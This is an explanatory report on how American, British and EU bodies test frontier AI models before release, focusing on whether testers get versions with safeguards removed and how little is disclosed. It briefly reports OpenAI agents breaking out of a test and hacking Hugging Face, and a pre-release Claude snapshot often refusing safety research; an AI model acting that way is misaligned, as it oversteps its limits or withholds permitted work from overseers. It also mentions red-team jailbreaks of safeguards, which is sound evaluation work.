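CAISI and UK AISI continued to test OpenAI's models in 2026. The GPT-5.5 system card has separate sections on their hacking evaluations. The GPT-5.6 card has sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor its reasoning.

UK AISI also tested versions with safeguards. By May 2026 its attack team had broken through the safeguards on the newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice, according to The Star.

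In September 2026 a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra "before public release" the previous week. The spokesperson was responding to questions about a different model, in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and did not mention which version of Astra the institute had. The government has therefore confirmed the timing, but the institute could have tested the finished product with every filter on.

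### CAISI's announcement of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to match instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In the announcement, NIST says developers "frequently" give CAISI models with "reduced or removed safeguards" so that the center can thoroughly evaluate abilities and risks relevant to national security.

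This is the clearest confirmation from the American side. It is also significant because NIST links the less protected models to measuring what a model can do, a use OpenAI's account does not mention. Governments say little about this kind of testing, so even a general statement is useful.

"Frequently" could describe very different practices. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and an official could fairly use the word whether 15 or 35 of them involved models with fewer safeguards. One developer might supply such a model every time and another never. It is also hard to calculate what share of pre-release tests used such models, because NIST does not say how many of the evaluations took place before release. It gives the total just after mentioning tests both before and after release, and says only that some involved advanced models that were still unreleased.

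"Reduced" is just as broad. It would cover both a helpful-only model behind working filters and the ordinary product with one classifier switched off, which could score very differently on a biology test. "Removed" is stronger, but NIST doesn't say how often safeguards were removed instead of reduced, or whether the removed safeguards included the model's refusals.

NIST names no developer in that sentence. The practice it describes must predate the three agreements announced that day, so it probably reflects CAISI's work with its earlier partners. The US government had announced two, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's statement fits the description. The plural "developers" makes it more likely that OpenAI had also given CAISI a version with fewer safeguards, although another company could have done so without announcing an agreement.

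In their Kimi K3 assessment two months later, CAISI and UK AISI described switching off system-level safeguards. This is more precise than "reduced or removed" because it specifies the layer, and it probably means that the American models in the comparison kept their refusal training.

### Google, xAI, Microsoft and Meta

The Future of Life Institute's index, which relies partly on companies' survey answers, is again the most informative source on Google and xAI. It reports the deepest access any outside tester received and the longest time any tester had. The tester with the deepest access may not have been the one with the most time, and neither was necessarily a government.

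Google DeepMind reported that outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro could at most send requests to a preview version with the safety filters disabled. The survey treats helpful-only access as a deeper level, so Google's answer implies that no outside tester had a helpful-only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version they had would presumably still refuse some requests, which could lower its scores on dangerous tasks. The longest access lasted between three and five weeks, longer than OpenAI reported for GPT-5. Testers had higher request limits than ordinary customers, but not unlimited requests.

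Google said its testers included civil society and commercial organisations but did not name them. UK AISI listed Google DeepMind as a testing partner in 2024, and The Star reports that UK AISI has found major safety gaps in Gemini. Neither source says whether UK AISI tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Google's practice may have changed since it signed the agreement with CAISI.

xAI reported the deepest access and the longest time. For Grok 4, it said that at least one outside tester had a "helpful-only" or base model, with no filters, and that the longest access was more than five weeks. It did not name any testers, so readers can't tell whether CAISI or UK AISI was among them. The index uses the same phrase about helpful-only or base models for OpenAI and for the Chinese company Z.ai, which suggests that the companies were choosing from a list of answers. The phrase combines two different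 things. A helpful-only model follows instructions readily, while a base model may need much more elicitation before it shows what it can do.

Microsoft's May 2026 agreement with CAISI allows testing before release, but the announcement does not mention any particular Microsoft model.

The index found no mention of outside testing before release for Meta's Llama 4. Meta is also not among the companies in the CAISI announcements of August 2024 and May 2026. Llama's weights are available to download, so either institute could remove the refusals itself after release. But by then Meta could no longer use the findings to decide whether to publish the weights.

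The publications of Britain's AI Security Institute do little to fill these gaps. Its trends report draws on tests of more than 30 systems, but combines the results to show general progress rather than to compare named models or developers. According to The Star, the institute also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

### Models that UK AISI did not receive

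Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving UK AISI any version of it. IT Pro reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

Three more models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, followed on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration did this with every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

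Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so what it did is less clear. The official's account is also hard to reconcile with the case of GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI had tested before release only weeks earlier. American testers may have already finished with Astra by then.

The administration reversed the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers are again allowed to give UK AISI early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill. The helpful-only access of 2025 also depended on that goodwill, so it is weak evidence of what the institute has received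 since.

### The disclosures compared

The last column lists what the named source leaves open in the statement concerned.

| Developer and model | Institute | Version stated | Who said it | What is unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, several models up to September 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | "Completely unprotected" to fully protected, including helpful-only variants | Anthropic | Which models had helpful-only variants, when, and for how long |
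| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Early snapshot, with access dated 22 September 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Which safeguards were on |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | Pre-release snapshot that often refused safety research | Souly and colleagues | Whether UK AISI had another version for tests of dangerous abilities |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Unnamed "government organizations" | Pre-release snapshots | Anthropic | Which organisations, which safeguards, and for how long |
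| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | None | AI Security Institute | Version, safeguards and length of access |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Unnamed outside evaluators | With harmlessness training, without it, or both | Anthropic | Which evaluators had which version |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | UK AISI | Helpful-only variants with "certain guardrails removed", selected mitigations disabled, account bans off | OpenAI | Which guardrails stayed, and whether UK AISI measured abilities without them |
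| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Early access, then the released product | OpenAI | Which versions CAISI used in its capability tests of other models |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | None, only that the test came before release | Cabinet Office, quoted by IT Pro | Version, safeguards and length of access |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed outside testers | At most, a preview with filters disabled; three to five weeks at the longest | Future of Life Institute | Whether either institute was among the testers |
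| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed outside testers | At most, a helpful-only or base model; more than five weeks at the longest | Future of Life Institute | Whether either institute was among the testers, and which of the two kinds of model they had |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | None | Future of Life Institute | Whether any outside testing took place before release |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, under the May 2026 agreements | CAISI | None | NIST | Which models and versions CAISI will receive |
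| Unnamed developers | CAISI | "Frequently", models with "reduced or removed safeguards" | NIST | Which developers, models and safeguards, and in how many tests |

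## Can a government insist on receiving a version without safeguards?

No American or British law requires a developer to give the government a model before release, with or without safeguards. The European Union can legally demand access to a model sold there, but it designed that power for investigations, not for routine testing before launch. Governments can also get access through other kinds of pressure. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic offered the administration expanded early access to get the controls lifted.

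### The American order of June 2026

CAISI's agreements with developers, including the ones it announced in May 2026, are voluntary, so a company that stopped sending models would break no law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not include all frontier companies.

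On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which put pre-release testing on a more formal basis. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to complete two tasks.

The first was to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The second was to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", organisations that get early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

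The order doesn't mention safeguards, refusals or model versions, so a developer could provide "access to covered frontier models" by sharing either a helpful-only model or the finished product with every filter in place. The order's conditions protect the developer, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and non-disclosure. They might make a company more willing to share a model without safeguards, but they don't require it to.

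The 30 days are a maximum and there is no minimum, so a developer could take part but give testers only two days. That is too short even for the quick automated tests that UK AISI described in 2024.

The order also defines covered models by hacking ability alone. It would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at virology, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements to test that model. Under section 3, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and NIST has only a consulting role.

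Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

### The framework of August 2026

Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported on 3 August that an official had confirmed the administration finished the framework on time, but had not explained how the government would report results or what it would measure. The government invites companies to take part but does not compel them, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

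The White House chose not to publish the framework, so its contents are known only from people who described them to reporters. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The framework reportedly applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, though one person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either term.

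Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early checkpoints. One advantage is that a launch-ready model should have fewer faults than the early o1 that the institutes tested in 2024.

But a launch-ready model has also been through refusal training. If companies follow the instruction literally, reviewers will get a version that may refuse some of the hacking tasks they most need to test. A developer could avoid this by sending both the launch-ready weights with the classifiers off and a helpful-only version made from the same checkpoint. OpenAI gave SecureBio roughly this combination for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither Nolan nor the other reporters mention any term calling for both versions.

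Some of the reported terms would suit tests of an unprotected model, but they are weak evidence that the models arrive without safeguards. The government is to hold submitted models in high-security environments and log access in detail, and the company's own employees would have limited use of the model during the review. Officials may have chosen these terms to prevent theft, or to keep companies from using dangerous models internally before anyone has checked them.

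According to Nolan's sources, the framework appears not to cover open-weight models, for which testing without safeguards matters most. CAISI can still test them under other arrangements, as it did with Kimi K3.

No public text of the order or the framework mentions safeguards. The closest thing to an official position is NIST's May 2026 statement, which describes only what developers have chosen to do.

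Another dispute is over who decides which models the government asks for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they don't depend on developers for money. If the NSA tested a version that refused many hacking tasks, a dangerous model could score below the threshold, and the government would never ask for the longer review.

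### Pressure without a testing law

The June export controls are the best evidence that an American government can get what it wants without a testing law. Forlini (2026) writes in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the controls, which applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively took both models off the market. A member of the House of Lords said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. Anthropic suspended the models for all users.

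IT Pro reports that the government was worried about a jailbreak, which Anthropic described as potentially narrow and not universal. The controls ended after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access. The published accounts don't specify which version the government would receive.

Executive Order 14409 does not prevent a repeat. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. A company deciding whether to join a voluntary review therefore knows that the government can still restrict its product by other means. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes how much permanent machinery it creates. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing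 regime".

Thierer's description goes further than the evidence. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out in July and that Google gave it early access to a cyber model the same month. The export controls may have led to this cooperation, but OpenAI had already been giving CAISI access for well over a year, and Google had signed an agreement in May. Export controls are also a clumsy way to get a particular test version, because the government would have to be willing to take a product from paying customers, including defenders who use it to fix software, over a dispute about refusals.

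The administration has since preferred to rely on promises from companies. In late September, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, with no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies choose and pay these auditors, so the commitment gives government testers no access to the models.

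Congress could require developers to provide a version without safeguards. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment. Nolan describes the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put frontier models under a civilian-led federal oversight framework. Neither bill looks close to passing, as Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

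### California's SB 53

California's binding law on frontier AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), does not give testers a right of access. As passed in 2025, the act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on their risk assessments when they release a model, and tell the state about serious incidents. A developer must disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it can comply by reporting that none did.

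*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California's law relies on companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The report argues that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. This is fair, because an official who has only a company's documents can check whether they are complete and consistent but can't find an ability that the company's tests missed.

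### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to letting a government insist on such a version. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if it can't tell from the company's documents whether the company has complied with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as a blog post by Enterprise DNA (2026) notes.

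Article 92 does not mention safeguards. The AI Office could argue that access to "the model" includes a version without refusals, since it can't find out what someone could do with stolen weights by testing a product that declines to answer. A company could reply that its helpful-only version is a separate research model that it has never sold in Europe. The office also needs grounds to investigate before it can use the article, which makes the article poorly suited to testing every new model in the weeks before launch.

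The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, deals more with outside testers. It calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to do the work. Charnock and colleagues found that the Code leaves "appropriate" largely undefined. The word may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes".

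They propose a reading of those three standards:

- "Best practice" would mean black-box access and minimal information, which might do for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
- "The state of the art" would mean grey-box access and substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in ability.
- "More innovative" processes would mean white-box access and comprehensive information, for a step-change in ability or for cases where the decision to release depends on the results.

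This is the researchers' interpretation and does not bind the AI Office. It also implies that whether testers face safeguards depends little on how deep their access is. Since Charnock and colleagues class helpful-only models and disabled classifiers as black-box access, a company could provide either at the lowest level. It could also give testers white-box access to a model that still refuses requests, although testers who can fine-tune that model could remove the refusals themselves.

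The Code's terms for monitoring a model after release are more explicit. They call for signatories to give independent evaluators the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. This is the most direct request for a safeguard-free version in any of these rules, but a company that has never made a helpful-only version need not create one. The evaluators also need not be government bodies, so a signatory could satisfy the Code without giving UK AISI or CAISI anything.

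Charnock and colleagues describe testers' access before release as currently ranging from none, or less than a week, to more than 20 business days. The 30 calendar days in the American order would be about 21 business days if a developer allowed all of them.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has never made access compulsory. In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior science minister, answered a written question about mandatory testing by saying that the AI Security Institute evaluates models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. His answer is in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

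For a time the government would not name the companies that took part. In January 2026, an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

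He said more on 8 July, in evidence to the Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), he told MPs that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving the institute recent core frontier models before deployment. He defended the voluntary system but said that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach.

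Two of the companies in the January question, xAI and Meta, are not on the July list. That doesn't prove they refused, since Narayan may have been giving examples. The word "core" also leaves room for a developer to withhold a variant or a restricted release, and eWeek didn't report which safeguards were on.

At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks". Narayan did not dispute this, according to the transcript (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He answered with a plan to gain bargaining power by securing enough chips, buying them from more suppliers and building selected technologies in Britain, but this will take years if it works.

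Parliament has pressed the government repeatedly. In the Commons in May, Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, since the institute's testing had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). Her example supports stronger rules on finished products more than a right to versions without safeguards, because the public version of Grok was enough to reveal the problem.

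A Lords debate on 16 June came closer to the question of access. In the transcript, Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said the institute had found ways round the guardrails of Mythos and Fable 5 before launch, including weaknesses that could let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said that Anthropic had released the models anyway, and that the institute should have a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister replied that the institute had tested both models and that the government had advised British companies on the risks. She said the institute had early access because developers respected it.

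In July another minister answered a question on AI legislation by citing a "regulation for growth Bill" and the institute's existing work, according to Westminster Brief. Britain had not announced any new statutory requirements by the time of eWeek's report in August. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked whether he was considering new statutory requirements.

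### Voluntary access in autumn 2026

Two months after Narayan's evidence, the voluntary system faced its hardest test so far. Much of what is known about that test comes from unnamed officials, so the table separates what someone has confirmed on the record from what newspapers have reported.

| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release | Cabinet Office statement to IT Pro | Confirmed by the British government |
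| Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without UK AISI testing | Financial Times, repeated by IT Pro | Launch confirmed. The Cabinet Office did not deny the lack of testing when asked |
| Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI but gave similar American organisations access | Financial Times | Reported. Anthropic had not replied to IT Pro, and its reason is unknown |
| The White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI | Politico, with a further report by Bloomberg | Reported, with support from an official in each government |
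| Anthropic complied with the request | Politico | Reported only as how things appeared |
| The White House reversed the request | The Telegraph, 11 October | Reported. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters, according to The Straits Times |

The White House request, which reportedly covered every new frontier model, may explain the Mythos 5.1 decision. The dates are consistent with this, but no one has confirmed a connection. Alternatively, Anthropic may have been cautious because of the export controls in June, or may have thought that a model for selected American customers didn't need a British test. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

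A British legal duty might not have changed the outcome for Mythos 5.1. Most product laws apply when a company sells something in the country. To cover this model, Parliament would have had to claim authority over a product that nobody in Britain could buy at first.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna are a different case if the companies sold them in Britain from the start. A British testing law would have given the companies a legal reason to refuse the White House's request, which had no legal force. They could also have obeyed both governments by launching later in Britain. The delay would have protected British users of the product for a few weeks, but not against stolen weights.

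Supporters of the voluntary system can point out that the reported reversal came less than three weeks after the three models launched, without any new law. But the British government did not control the outcome, and researchers from the Oxford Martin School had told MPs in July that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) notes that the Commons science committee published a similar warning the next day, which also covered access through allies.

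The autumn reports all concern whether UK AISI would receive a model at all. A government that can't insist on the ordinary version is in a weak position to bargain over which safeguards are on.

### The case for a legal duty

Supporters of a legal duty to provide a version without safeguards can argue that voluntary testing covers the most willing companies, which may not be the ones with the most dangerous models, and that companies now decide which version testers get, whatever the testers ask for. A law could specify the version and the minimum time for testing, and apply the same terms to every developer above a certain size. Compliance should require little extra work from the leading companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI already make helpful-only versions for their own tests.

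A law that compels a company to hand over a model can't easily make the company help testers use it. Much of what made UK AISI's access useful in 2025, such as custom configurations and inside knowledge of the safeguards, came from companies that wanted to help. A reluctant company could comply by supplying a helpful-only model that works badly with tools, without giving testers access to its chain of thought or anyone to answer their questions. The model would probably score low in tests, which could be worse than having no result if ministers took the scores as reassurance.

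This objection is serious if the duty is badly written, but weaker if the law also covers information and technical support, as the EU Code does in general terms. It also depends on developers cooperating without a legal duty, and some would give no access before release.

### The case for voluntary terms

The British government's main argument is that good relations produce early access. The record of 2025 supports this, since both American companies gave UK AISI more than any law required. Voluntary terms can also change quickly to keep up with testing methods, which have changed a great deal since 2023. A statute passed that year might have guaranteed only API access to the finished product.

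Defenders of voluntary terms can also argue that a developer should be free to refuse a testing body whose security it doubts. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. But the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers use the model through a monitored API, so requiring access need not create another copy that could be stolen.

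The best reply to the argument from good relations is that outsiders can disrupt those relations. As far as anyone has reported, UK AISI did nothing to cause its loss of access in September. The White House intervened for its own reasons, and the companies had much more to fear from the US government than from the British one. A legal minimum would still let a friendly developer offer more access.

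A government could have a right to test models without a right to block their release, which would be a much larger demand. It could require the largest developers to give a single testing body a helpful-only version, where one exists, some weeks before launch, and leave the decision to release with the company. Opponents often treat such a duty as the first step to licensing, in which a company needs permission to release a model, and the peer who spoke in June did want a power to block launches. In Britain, even a duty limited to testing would have to deal with models that companies launch only abroad. In the United States, where most of these companies are based, the obstacle is mainly political.

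## How can the public tell which version was tested?

The public usually can't tell, because governments and developers rarely publish enough about any one test. Outsiders can repeat a test on the released product, but not on a helpful-only version, which developers don't sell. So outsiders have to rely on what the testers and the developer disclose, and the American testers have disclosed very little since June 2026.

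### What a reader needs to know

To interpret a government test, a reader needs five facts:

- **The checkpoint.** A result describes one saved copy of the model, which the developer may have trained further before release.
- **The safeguards that were off.** A report should name each layer, because "without safeguards" is ambiguous on its own.
- **Fine-tuning rights.** Testers who can retrain a model can remove its refusals themselves, so it matters much less if the developer gave them no helpful-only version.
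- **The time allowed.** Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build custom software or rerun failed tests.
- **Who approved publication.** If the developer could block or edit the report, the absence of bad news in it is less reassuring.

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron and says in its press release that the model was "tested by a government institute before release". Either of the tests below would make that claim true.

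| | Thorough test | Brief test |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Launch checkpoint | Copy saved six weeks before launch |
| Safeguards off | Refusals and classifiers | None |
| Fine-tuning | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Time | 25 business days | 3 business days |
| Approval of the report | The institute decides | The company must agree in writing |
| Score on hacking tasks | 70 per cent | 14 per cent |

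If the danger threshold were 60 per cent, the thorough test would result in a warning but the brief one would not. Someone who read only the press release couldn't tell which test took place.

Test results sometimes help narrow down which version was tested. Frequent refusals rule out a helpful-only version, as with the Claude Opus 4.5 snapshot that often declined to help with safety research. A lack of refusals is less informative, because models with full refusal training also answer harmless exam questions.

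### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause would last while the government implemented its new executive order on AI testing.

Later accounts support the report. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In his letter, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Budd accepts that AI raises real security concerns. He argues that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's earlier reports on flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

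In November the Associated Press reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. The government had finished its testing framework three months earlier, so the halt continued after at least that part of the order had been carried out. But CAISI and UK AISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, after the reported instruction to stop publishing. The halt may therefore apply mainly to American models, though no official has confirmed this.

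The Associated Press also reported, citing two former officials, that the centre's staff have an informal reporting arrangement with the White House. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, according to the story on ABC News. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The story gives no example of an altered finding, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. But if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't check whether its findings have changed.

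ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety testing, in which the American road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the data and shares it with the public. An AI test report needs more detail about what was tested, because its readers can't assume, as car buyers can, that the tested version was much like the one released.

If CAISI started publishing again, its reports might still not specify which version it tested. In 2024, it and UK AISI said that the version of OpenAI's o1 they tested lacked its "full set of mitigations", but not which ones were missing. But the halt in publishing makes the public more dependent on developers for news of CAISI's tests, and developers have a commercial interest in how those tests look.

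### The unpublished framework

The framework that the White House completed in August could contain a general rule on which versions companies should submit. The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

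Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework is supposed to set confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for the government's access to models, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The rules on what testers may tell the public are therefore probably in a document that the public can't read.

It may also be unclear who is responsible for publishing results. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials from various parts of the administration, rather than one office or agency, will carry out the reviews.

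Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It sued on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

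On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter and its index of the records, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal. One record is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", another is a draft executive order, and the other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. Bot Mutiny's account of the index doesn't mention safeguards or model versions.

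Even if a court ordered the framework's release, the public would learn only what the government asks companies for. The public would need a report on a particular model's test to find out which version the government tested.

### The reasons for secrecy, and the critics' answer

The government cited four exemptions in its letter: national security, information protected by a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential business information, and privileged material such as legal advice and presidential communications. It said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It applied the business exemption to the messages about trusted partners because it had drawn the partners' names from confidential customer lists. It relied on the other three exemptions for the framework itself.

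The use of the national security exemption appears to conflict with what a White House official said in August. The exemption applies only to classified information. The executive order classifies the hacking tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. When Axios asked about the framework, the official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government may have classified all or part of the framework after that reply. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed.

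The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) mentions another defence, that the framework is still evolving. This could support a claim of privilege, which often protects drafts and advice that officials give before a decision, but an official had already told Axios that the framework was complete. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request for the framework and argues that the agencies involved have no executive privilege to invoke.

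Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepts that the government may have good reasons to classify the tests themselves. But he told The Daily Signal that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that the public will not learn the evaluation criteria or the reasoning behind the outcomes.

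Chilson's distinction is a good one. If the government published its hacking tasks, developers could train models on them and attackers might learn something useful. Neither would happen if the government disclosed that testers had the launch checkpoint for 12 business days with the classifiers off.

A more serious security worry is that disclosing a test of an unprotected model could show thieves where to look for one. But Anthropic and OpenAI have already said they make helpful-only versions and give them to government testers. An institute could also wait until its access ends to describe the version.

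### OpenAI's terms for private assessors

Developers can restrict publication too. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with private organisations that test its models before release. The contracts require assessors to submit their research to OpenAI and get its written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews submissions for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

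The restrictions are tighter for versions without safeguards. The contracts treat the outputs of any "non-public" model as confidential, along with work the assessor produced by using it. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released that version to the general public by the proposed publication date. Launching a product therefore lifts this restriction for results from the launch version, but not for results from a helpful-only version, which OpenAI never releases.

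In one contract excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. By then the model would probably be several generations old. The contract's terms are also confidential, which might prevent an assessor from explaining the limits on its access.

METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have all published work on OpenAI's models after OpenAI reviewed it, and OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results. Readers still can't see what an assessor removed to get approval, or which reports were never published.

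CAISI and UK AISI have separate agreements with OpenAI and may have negotiated different rights from those in these contracts. The publication terms in the government agreements would show whether OpenAI can block a government report.

### Three dimensions of access

Charnock and colleagues (January 2026) propose that developers and testers describe access along three dimensions: the model, information about it, and time. Model access ranges from black-box to white-box.

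The information dimension covers training data, the set-up of the finished product, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. A developer can disclose a little or a lot about each. For example, OpenAI made a minimal disclosure when it assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A comprehensive disclosure would include full internal reports and transcripts.

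The researchers use the EU Code's figure for evaluation time, which is at least 20 business days for most evaluations. They found no company that had given outside evaluators longer, though xAI reported access of more than five weeks for Grok 4, which would be over 25 business days.

One dimension can partly make up for another. For instance, a tester who can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word needs fewer repeated runs to get a reliable score, which saves time. But some hidden flaws are very hard to find with black-box access, even if testers have all the training data.

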